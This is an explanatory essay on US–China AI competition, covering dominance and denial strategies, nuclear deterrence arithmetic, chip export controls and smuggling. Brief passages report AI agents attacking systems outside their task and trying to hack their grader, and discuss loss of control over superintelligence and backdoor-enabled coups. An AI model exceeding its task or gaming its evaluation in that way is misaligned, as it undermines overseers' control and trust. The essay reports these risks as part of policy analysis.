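For a better model to give its holder an advantage over a rival, people have to get access to it, build it into working systems and reorganise to make use of it. The rival must then end up worse off even after responding. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, adds that even AGI, meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, would have to do specific valuable jobs better or more cheaply than the alternatives.

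When a country's companies lead in AI, its armed forces may not be able to count on that lead. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on the American government's classified networks. It then refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. One country's advances can also help companies in another, as when the American coding company Cursor built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one.

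Armed forces integrate AI models more slowly than the models' release suggests. Under its Pentagon contract, OpenAI offers its models only through the cloud, so troops can't build them into weapons or field equipment. An enemy would also try to cut the connection early in a war. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programmes stall between prototype and trusted use because they lack clean data, clear authority and systems that can support the new software.

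Some benefits of AI require an organisation to give up what it is good at. A 2026 RAND study by Burdette, Heim and others suggests that AI could shift the balance from a few excellent weapons towards large numbers of cheap uncrewed ones (summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*). The United States has spent decades buying excellent weapons, and if it just adds AI to those, it may gain less than a country with worse AI models but more drones.

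A rival's response can cancel the remaining advantage of a lead in AI. The RAND team expects AI to make forces easier to find by quickly combining data from many sensors. It also expects the other side to use AI to organise decoys and deception, which would leave the contest between finding and hiding undecided. The team therefore advises the Pentagon not to plan on an unassailable first-mover advantage.

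### Five mechanisms and five races

CNAS assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and asks how it could change the balance between the United States and China. It proposes five mechanisms:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more control over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions
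- downstream political effects

A lead in AI does not necessarily help the country that holds it. The first country to get AGI may also be the first to lose control of it, or to face unrest when many people lose their jobs. CNAS's advice on competing with China includes programmes to cushion those social effects, which makes sense if a country could lose its domestic cohesion.

*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre's 2025 summary of their *Foreign Affairs* article, divides the competition into five races. One is the race to innovate, which they equate with the race for AGI. Two more are to use AI in national security organisations and across the economy. Another is to supply the chips, data centres and standards on which the rest of the world runs AI. The last is a race to the bottom, in which both countries cut corners on safety, and the aim is to stay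 out of it. Kahl and Mitre think the United States has a narrow lead in innovation and a far more precarious position in the other four.

Qian disputes that judgement in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, a December 2026 article, arguing that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't make up for missing chips. Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. A theory of victory should provide one, because without such a theory any lead looks too small.

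### Does a small lead grow or fade?

The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. This can be true if the two countries absorb it at different speeds. If the United States gets a model four months before China but needs 36 months to put it into service, while China needs 30, China fields it two months earlier. Ukraine is a real example, since it has no frontier model of its own yet is ahead of the United States in some uses of AI in drones.

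The argument is weaker for software that organizations can use with little adaptation. If a model finds a flaw in a widely used program, an intelligence agency could exploit it within days, and a rival four months behind may not know the flaw exists. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) argues that although breakthroughs will spread quickly to rivals, the short period before they do is a chance to build a lasting advantage. It recommends that the government prepare in advance, so that it can assess a discovery and deploy something based on it before others do.

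The argument that a lead in AI will grow assumes that AI can speed up AI research. The leader would use its best model to build the next one sooner, and that one to go faster still. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in the *Situational Awareness* series, predicted that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. An early lead might then become a decisive strategic advantage, large enough to overcome all opposition.

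The leader's advantage in ability could grow even if its lead in months does not. Suppose the leader has a first-generation model at month 0, and the next three generations take eight, four and two months because each helps build its successor. The leader reaches the fourth generation at month 14. A rival that follows the same path four months later is then still on the second, which it reached at month 12. The rival is still four months behind, but the gap has grown from one generation at the start to two.

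Rivals can shorten a lead by copying from the leader. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that the American advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, but that the actual lead is about 6.5 months. The Institute attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Chinese developers, like OpenAI and Anthropic, also say that their own models already speed up their research, so the leader isn't the only one with that benefit.

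Current measurements don't settle whether leads grow. CAISI sees the gap widening, the Artificial Analysis index shows it roughly steady, and the UK institute found it narrowing. A gap that widened on private tests, in ability as well as in months, would favour the view that leads grow, especially if the leader's new models also came at shorter intervals. Even then, researchers would have to rule out the possibility that American companies had become better at preventing distillation. If AI took over more of the research while the gap stayed flat, that would suggest that chips or experiments were the limit, or that rivals were copying as fast as the leader advanced. The military claim needs different evidence, from exercises and wars in which the side with slightly worse models had put them to use sooner.

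## Can dominance end a competition?

Dominance can end a competition when the winner can take control of the loser's country and the loser cannot destroy the winner first. That was Germany's situation in 1945. Allied armies had overrun most of the country by the time it surrendered in May, and in June the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union took supreme authority. They could then disband the German armed forces, try the surviving leaders and divide the territory without any German government's consent.

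The defeat of Iraq in 2003 was quicker but settled less. American-led forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, and the occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army in May. Saddam Hussein's government could no longer compete with the United States, but other groups could still fight. An insurgency began within months, and American troops stayed until 2011, so securing the result took far longer than the invasion.

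### The atomic monopoly

Neither Germany nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had none until August 1949. From 1945 until then, only the United States had atomic bombs. Those four years are probably the nearest historical parallel to a decisive lead in AI.

Some prominent people wanted to use the advantage before it disappeared. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured preventive war, an attack on a rival before it grows stronger. Officials also discussed preventive war, but the United States never adopted it.

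One reason is that the American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds. In 1947 the United States had only about a dozen bombs, while the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe. NSC-68, a 1950 policy paper for President Truman, judged that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb by then, but the doubt about surrender applied even more strongly to the monopoly years, when the American stockpile was smaller.

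The monopoly also did not prevent Soviet pressure. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads and railways into West Berlin. The United States moved bombers to Britain as a warning, but an airlift of food and coal kept the city going until Moscow lifted the blockade the following May.

Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, notes in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) that many of the atomic bomb's developers had expected an enduring advantage. Drexel argues that nuclear diplomacy later did more to defeat the Soviet Union than nuclear superiority did. That is a large claim about forty years of history, and alliances and economic growth surely mattered too. A narrower claim is easier to defend, that the United States had a temporary advantage and its leaders would not start a war to make it permanent.

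### The loser's warheads

A rival that already has nuclear weapons is much harder to dominate. Heim and colleagues reject dominance as a theory of victory against such a rival because it can lose a conventional war and still annihilate the winner. Trying to dominate it might also provoke a nuclear attack. If the United States destroyed enough of China's armed forces and industry to stop it fighting, the Communist Party might believe its survival was at stake and use its nuclear weapons.

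A country seeking dominance would therefore have to disarm its rival first, and destroying nearly all the warheads is not enough. Suppose the rival has N warheads and the attacker destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. On average, N(1 − p) warheads survive, and the chance that none survives is pᴺ. The table gives the results for a hypothetical arsenal of 600 warheads.

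| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6 | 0.24% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 94% |

An attacker that destroys 99 per cent of its opponent's warheads should expect to lose several cities. Missile defences that stopped nine out of ten of the surviving warheads would raise the overall success rate to 99.9 per cent, but there would still be a 45 per cent chance of at least one getting through.

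The rival can also prepare. If it doubles its arsenal to 1,200 warheads and the attacker still destroys 99 per cent of them, 12 survive on average, and the chance that none survive falls to about one in 170,000. The rival could also plan to launch as soon as its sensors detected an attack, although that would make a false alarm more dangerous for both countries.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that each warhead survives or fails independently. Suppose instead that one cyberattack on the rival's command system had a 99 per cent chance of disabling all 600, otherwise disabling none. The average number of survivors would still be six, but there would be a 99 per cent chance that none survived. AI would probably need a method of this kind, which works on everything at once, to defeat nuclear retaliation. The attacker would have to trust it, without a full rehearsal, to work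 against submarines, mobile launchers and silos, which have different weaknesses.

### The case for dominance through AI

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine" among people who expect superintelligence soon. The four researchers work at ControlAI and Conjecture, two organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and they are reporting the doctrine, not endorsing it. It has four steps:

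1. AI systems take over most or all AI research, so the abilities of human researchers no longer limit progress.
2. The leader's systems improve faster than anyone else's, and even a small lead grows until nobody can close it.
3. The leader applies those systems to weapons, defences and industry, and gains a decisive strategic advantage. It can then neutralise any rival's defences quickly and at little cost to itself.
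4. The leader uses this advantage, or the threat of it, to stop all other advanced AI programmes.

In *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He puts the coalition's military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a much shorter lead in superintelligence could have the same effect because AI would do decades of military research in that time. If AI progress became explosive, a few months might be enough.

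The Gulf War is a better example of winning a battle than of ending a competition, because Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years, until the 2003 invasion removed him. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear arsenals too. In his scenario, better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces, and automated factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

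Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a more defensive case. He compares advanced AI to a country of ten million people with Nobel-level expertise in every field. He said in ChinaTalk's interview *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* that such a workforce would speed up science and the economy, and would probably also help a country analyse intelligence and control swarms of drones. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Amadori and colleagues quote, he hopes that democracies can turn superiority in AI into a durable advantage. He calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. His stated purpose is to keep autocracies from conquering or sabotaging democracies, which requires superiority but doesn't require taking away China's ability to compete.

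By September 2026 Amodei also wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek coordination with China. He still wants the United States to stay ahead. Qian quotes him as saying that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, so he wants to keep that lead as large as possible.

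### Would a lead become decisive?

The evidence for automated research has grown. In June 2026 Drexel wrote that even many optimistic researchers doubted that AI would soon improve itself faster than people could improve it. Three months later Amodei reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. The doctrine requires a further stage, in which AI does nearly all the research and neither chip shortages nor slow experiments hold it back.

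A faster leader does not necessarily get further ahead, because rivals can copy it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Besides training on American models' outputs, these developers use methods that American companies have already shown to work, and pick up ideas from publications, gossip and possibly spies. The article estimates that all this help roughly halves the United States' potential lead. The gap could still grow if American companies became much better at keeping their work secret.

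Even a growing lead may not be decisive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify two conditions that superintelligence would have to meet to be decisive. It would have to cause a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match gradual gains or intervene before the leader was far enough ahead. It would also have to prevent a nuclear power from making a credible threat to retaliate.

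Aschenbrenner predicts several ways of defeating nuclear weapons but does not estimate how reliable each would have to be. Some would also take time. A company can improve software very quickly, but a country has to build, test and position millions of drones or thousands of interceptors. The rival might notice and put its forces on alert. A disarming attack might still be possible. Submarines are hard to find because current sensors are limited, and AI might help to overcome those limits. But the attacker would need great confidence in several untested technologies at once, and could lose its own cities if it was wrong.

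Amodei's warning about China has a similar gap. He argues that if Chinese projects took the lead, they could militarily dominate democracies, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei leaves out the steps between taking the lead and dominating militarily. Drones need minerals, factories and trained units as well as a good model. If these requirements would keep China from dominating the United States, they should also make it hard for the United States to dominate China. The cases aren't perfectly symmetrical, since China's larger manufacturing base might let it build more weapons around a given model.

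### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions motivating a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race, because they make racing extremely dangerous. For the sake of argument, they accept that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Without these assumptions, the United States would have much less reason to race.

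The most immediate danger is war. If Chinese leaders thought that an American project was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they might attack its data centres while they still could. They could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the United States would not respond with all-out war. (A proposal called MAIM would turn the threat of such sabotage into a deliberate deterrent.)

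Katzke and Futerman see three ways around this danger, and they find a problem with each. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The United States might hide its project, but it would need so much electricity and so many chips and people that China would probably notice. China might hold back because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Better security would make it harder for China to keep up by stealing the research, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

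The leader might also lose control of its own system. An AI that could defeat any army would threaten its makers if it stopped following their instructions. The rapid progress that would make a lead decisive would also leave little time to develop ways to control the system. Amodei describes a less serious incident in 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He expects that a more capable swarm with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage.

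Even if the leading country kept control of its AI, a small group inside it would hold overwhelming power. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the AI overrides the government. An engineer or hacker might make this possible by hiding a backdoor in the system. A country that entered the race to defend democracy could lose its own democracy even if it won.

China's reaction to Amodei's September essay supports part of this argument. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, and the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and confrontation, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The reaction suggests that Americans can't rely on Beijing to see their superiority as defensive, even when they intend it that way, though it doesn't show that China would attack an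 American data centre.

The argument is weaker if leaders are unsure that superintelligence would be decisive. Suppose leaders in both countries put the chance at 10 per cent. Developing AI quickly would still bring ordinary economic benefits, while bombing a nuclear power's data centres would still be extremely risky. Both countries could race without much fear of attack. The danger rises as leaders become more convinced that the winner takes everything, so saying so may make racing less safe. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes President Trump: "Whoever wins AI, wins." It contrasts that view with a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a larger prize for the winner leaves less room for an agreement acceptable to both sides.

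### What would the winner do?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks what would happen if the United States got AGI a year before China, without a war and without losing control. China would then know that AGI is possible and have an urgent reason to catch up. If the United States did nothing, it might have a year of very fast economic growth before China had AGI too.

Branwen considers more forceful options, including a huge hacking campaign against Chinese AI projects and air strikes on mainland China. The United States might also share the technology in the hope of buying China off. Anyone who favours racing should say which of these the government would choose, and why it wouldn't settle for something easier. Branwen does not accept the answer that the AGI will think of something, because the government might refuse to carry out any of the AGI's workable plans.

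The atomic monopoly strengthens this objection. Von Neumann at least had a plan that might have preserved American supremacy, as Branwen points out, but the United States was never going to carry it out. An advocate of racing could reply that a year of superintelligence would give the United States far better options than a dozen atomic bombs did, perhaps including a way to disable Chinese data centres without killing anyone. That might make leaders more willing to act. But they would still be attacking a nuclear-armed country, and they would have only a year to decide.

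Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once an American victory is clearly coming. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous AI. He expects China to agree because it would know it could no longer win.

If the deal worked, coercion rather than dominance would end the competition, since China would be choosing to stop. But Aschenbrenner himself expects a strong incentive to disable a rival's computers before the rival's lead becomes irreversible, and China would feel that incentive most just as the offer arrived. Chinese leaders would also have to believe that a country with overwhelming power, and all its future presidents, would keep a promise that nobody could enforce.

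Another answer is to use the lead to work on safety. Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Aschenbrenner also wants a lead large enough for the United States to slow down at dangerous moments. A six-month pause would leave the country 18 months ahead if it started with a two-year lead, but four months behind a rival that kept going if it started with a two-month lead.

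Time spent on safety cannot also be used to dominate a rival. This conflict is especially clear in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human limits on the pace. The dominance doctrine relies on this process to make a small lead decisive. Amodei's policy by November 2026 was therefore to stay ahead of China while giving up the fastest route to dominance.

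### The danger of a rival winning first

Advocates of racing can accept many of these dangers and still argue that holding back would be worse. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, that authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democracies stopped or slowed down. He saw no way to persuade them to stop or to enforce an agreement. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, because robotic soldiers and police would never join a rebellion or a coup.

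Katzke and Futerman use an example to show why a government might race despite the risks. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares mainly about national survival will go ahead, because that is the smaller risk.

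The conclusion depends on what else the government considers. If racing also brings an independent 15 per cent risk of a catastrophic war, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.9 × 0.85), or 23.5 per cent, and holding back becomes safer. Holding back would also be safer if an agreement both sides could verify cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20 per cent to 5 per cent.

Slowing down may also help China less than Amodei's January essay assumed. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would wait roughly six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without necessarily losing its lead, although limits on its companies' computing power would reduce that lead somewhat. This reasoning would fail if Chinese developers became able to advance quickly without learning from American models.

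Fear of a rival's dominance is a good reason not to fall far behind, but a weaker reason to seek dominance. Drexel thinks the Manhattan Project was indispensable because it would have been catastrophic for America's adversaries to get the bomb first. That reasoning justified building the bomb, but it did not require the United States to stop everyone else from ever having one. To avoid being dominated by China, the United States would need nuclear forces that could survive an attack and AI good enough to defend them. It could have both while China remained a capable competitor.

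## Can denial keep a rival from its goal?

Denial can keep a rival from a specific objective, such as holding an island, without destroying its ability to compete. In AI, the main attempt at denial has been American restrictions on China's supply of chips. These have left China with far less computing power than the United States, but China's best models are only months behind.

### From Snyder to the Falklands

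Rushby's *An introduction to deterrence by denial* (2025) reports that in 1960 Glenn Snyder described deterrence by denial as the ability to stop an opponent from gaining anything by an attack. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), Snyder asked how a government should balance preventing an attack against fighting one off. In a passage that Yamashita quotes, he wrote that deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defence reduces its capability to do harm. Forces built for denial can do both. Tanks that fail to discourage an invasion can still fight it, whereas a failed threat of nuclear retaliation leaves the defender with little except revenge. This is one reason the experts in Rushby's survey tend to think denial is more reliable than punishment.

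Britain failed to deter Argentina from invading the Falklands, but then succeeded at denial by retaking the islands. Before the war, Britain kept only a few dozen marines there and had announced the withdrawal of its one naval patrol ship in the area, so Argentina had little reason to expect that an invasion would fail. Argentine forces landed on 2 April 1982. A month later a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano*, and the main Argentine warships stayed near the mainland for the rest of the war. British troops landed on 21 May and advanced on the capital, Stanley, where the garrison surrendered on 14 June.

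British soldiers retook the Falklands by force, so persuasion mainly matters in explaining why Argentina did not try again. Heim and colleagues attribute this to Argentina's realisation that it could not hold the islands. But General Galtieri, the head of the military government, lost power within days, and the new leaders had less reason to continue a war that had ruined him. The case fits denial well but does not prove that denial alone ended the war.

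### Sinking an invasion force

Heim and colleagues want the United States to end a war over Taiwan in a similar way. Chinese troops would have to cross about 100 miles of sea, and those who landed would need a steady supply of food, fuel and ammunition. If American and allied forces destroyed enough of the ships and aircraft carrying troops and supplies, the troops ashore would run short and get no reinforcements. With no prospect of success, Chinese leaders would have reason to stop before they lost more equipment that took decades to build.

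Proponents of denial argue that it risks less escalation than cost imposition. To make China give up Taiwan through pain alone, the United States would have to threaten something that Chinese leaders value even more. Attacks on anything that important might lead them to strike the American homeland or use nuclear weapons. Heim and colleagues call the search for targets whose loss would hurt enough, but not too much, the "Goldilocks challenge". Sinking a troopship avoids much of this problem because it makes the invasion less likely to succeed, however little Chinese leaders value the ship itself.

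The advantage shrinks if the United States also has to bomb ports, airfields and missile launchers on the Chinese mainland. *Legacies Worth Considering* (Zilincik, 2026), a review of how strategists use the word "denial", found that they disagree on whether such strikes count as denial. A president who chose denial because it seemed safer would need to know whether the armed forces' plan included them.

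Some critics doubt that a failed invasion would end the war. Heim and colleagues accept that China might switch to a blockade or to bombing, but they point out that no nation has ever surrendered its sovereignty to either. China could instead stop fighting and claim to have taught its enemy a lesson, as it did when it withdrew from Vietnam in 1979. If China kept fighting, the United States could still turn to cost imposition as a last resort. But cost-imposing measures such as blockades take months or years to work, so the United States would lose time in a long war by not starting them earlier.

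The essay *How War in Taiwan Ends* calls denial "only a partial answer" for a different reason. China might settle for seizing some of Taiwan's outlying islands, which are much easier to reach than the main island. That would be bad for Taiwan, but it might also make it easier for Beijing to stop fighting, because it might give Beijing a success to announce.

Others argue that China has become too strong for denial to work. Heim and colleagues reply that landing an army by sea is extremely difficult, that China has never done it in a modern war, and that the United States is still ahead in submarines and long-range strike. Wargames give this reply some support. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, simulated an invasion 24 times, and the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated it in most scenarios. They also lost dozens of ships, hundreds of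 aircraft and tens of thousands of service members, according to the copy of the report published by The Republic of Agora (2023). The result depended on Taiwan's army holding out and on American forces using bases in Japan. The games are decent evidence that the allies could stop an invasion, but much weaker evidence that Beijing would then give up, since players in Washington can only guess how it would respond.

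### The evidence from bombing

Nobody can directly test a theory about a war over Taiwan, but the record of coercive bombing offers a rough comparison. Robert Pape's 1996 study covered 33 air campaigns between 1917 and 1991. For each campaign, he judged how vulnerable the target's civilians and military strategy were, and compared this with whether the target gave in. He studied five of the cases much more closely: Germany and Japan in the Second World War, Korea, Vietnam, and Iraq in 1991.

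Pape concluded that conventional bombing of civilians almost never produces concessions, and that bombing works when it makes the target's military plan look hopeless. Vietnam is a useful test because the same two countries fought with different results. Between 1965 and 1968, American bombing did little to a guerrilla war that needed few supplies, and North Vietnam conceded nothing important. In 1972 North Vietnam was attacking with tanks and artillery, which needed a great deal of fuel and ammunition. Bombing could stop that offensive, and North Vietnam accepted terms it had previously refused. (The United States had also softened its own terms by then, so bombing can't take all the credit.)

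Pape makes an exception for nuclear weapons. According to a summary of the earlier article *Coercion and Military Strategy*, threats to civilians can work in nuclear disputes, although they rarely work in conventional ones.

Horowitz and Reiter's *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001) later tested the argument statistically, using every attempt at coercion by air power from 1917 to 1999. Of the 53 attempts, 19 succeeded (36 per cent), as quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). The study used probit analysis, which estimates how each of several factors changes the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Coercion was more likely to work when the target was more vulnerable militarily, but neither greater civilian vulnerability nor the target's type of government made a difference. Demanding a change of leadership made success less likely, which supports the advice to keep war aims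 narrow.

Two studies with different methods reached the same main result, so it deserves some weight. But 53 cases are few enough that a small, real effect of civilian suffering could go undetected. Hindsight may also bias the coding, because a researcher who knows that a government gave in may be more likely to judge its military plan vulnerable. The comparison with AI is loose too, because an offensive that runs out of fuel has failed, while a laboratory that can't get enough chips this year can try again next year with better methods.

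### Objectives and inputs

The bombing evidence concerns rivals who came to believe they could not achieve an objective, whereas export controls deny a rival the inputs it needs to pursue one. Zilincik traces a similar split to two schools of military thought. Nuclear strategists such as Snyder saw denial as a way to change an adversary's mind, so they wanted it to be visible. Naval theorists of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries wanted to restrict what an enemy could do at sea. For them, denial was useful even if the enemy never changed its mind, and a surprise attack could achieve it.

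A country denied an input can still reach its objective by finding a substitute, using less, or discovering that the input was never essential. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that American policy overlooks this by treating the computing power used to train a model as a measure of its danger. Ukraine's armed forces run small AI models on devices about one-fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200 chip. Developers could also use Zhousidun, a Chinese-made collection of images, to train software to pick out radars and missile equipment on American destroyers without a giant data centre. If Washington's aim is to keep China from having AI-guided weapons, chip controls will miss many of them. The controls are better suited to the largest general-purpose models, which need tens of thousands of chips or more.

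Chinese leaders may also care less about those models than Americans assume. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a Chinese policy focused on economic and industrial uses, with a target of a $100 billion AI industry by 2030 and more than $1 trillion of added value elsewhere. Scarce chips also make that target harder to reach, because companies need them to run models as well as train them. But a country can meet much of such a target with year-old models.

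### From CoCom to the chip controls

In 1949 the United States and its allies created CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to deny the Soviet bloc weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses. Its members agreed on lists of controlled items, and any member could block an exception. CoCom was not based on a treaty, so each government enforced the lists itself.

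The Soviet Union looked for ways around CoCom's export controls. In the late 1960s it decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, which had gone on sale in 1964, and its versions appeared in the early 1970s. In the 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary secretly sold it milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, with controllers from a Norwegian company. Soviet computing stayed years behind, but central planning also held it back, so it is hard to say how much of the lag CoCom caused. The members dissolved CoCom in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

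The United States applied the same idea to AI in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The rules limited a chip's processing power and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing chips just below the limits, which Washington tightened a year later, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains. Japan and the Netherlands also restricted chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML restricts exports of its most advanced circuit-printing machines to China, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland.

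American policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences worldwide, but the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, in April and allowed them again three months later. In December it agreed to license the much better H200. Reuters reports that by May 2026 the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies.

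Chinese companies had also found they could rent chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting this, effective three days later. Data centres abroad now need a licence to give Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Existing operators have 90 days to get one. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. This exemption could be hard to police because Alibaba and ByteDance run such systems and also build advanced models.

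China has restrictions on rare earths, and on 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and gives open-source exports a simpler licence. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. The draft is therefore a mild form of denial. The controls could become stricter if China's best models pulled ahead and their developers stopped releasing the weights.

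### Have the controls kept China short of computing power?

The best evidence for the controls is how few advanced chips China can make. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, to make less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Feith, arguing for controls at the Hudson Institute, says Huawei's newest chip still lags behind the H100 that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Of 22 notable models developed in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026).

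Smuggling is the best evidence against export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. Trade records also suggest smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

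The rules are difficult to enforce. In December 2025 an American officer went to a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on a company's Nvidia servers. Prosecutors say the company had sent the real servers to China and showed the officer dummies with labels peeled from the real ones. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that only eight such officers covered the whole world in 2025. The government plans to have 20 by the end of 2026 and perhaps 65 a year later.

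The Institute for Progress estimates that rented chips supply 24 per cent of China's AI computing power in 2026, about as much as smuggled chips, which supply 22 per cent. The November rule could therefore make a large difference. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* calculates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's total but a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models, because they are in bigger clusters. Data-centre companies are already reacting. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

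Washington is also undoing part of this with its own licences. If all 900,000 approved chips were H200s and reached their buyers, they would equal about a fifth of the 4.6 million H100s that the institute thinks China can use, or nearly as much as China rents. Many may never arrive, because Beijing discourages its companies from buying American chips, although it made exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

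The controls may help China build its own chip industry, because companies that would have preferred Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links the controls to faster Chinese chip production, and ServerNews reports that Huawei has brought forward its next training chip by nine months. Chinese makers of chipmaking tools are also steadily gaining market share. But Beijing wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, and its pressure on companies to avoid American chips would protect Huawei even without the controls. So far the added production is small compared with what China can't buy, though that could change within a decade if Chinese toolmakers learn to build replacements for ASML's machines.

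### Have they kept China from building good models?

The effect on models is much less clear. The United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for training as China, but its models are only about half a year ahead. Gupta and Reddie point out that Chinese companies trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that the controls allowed.

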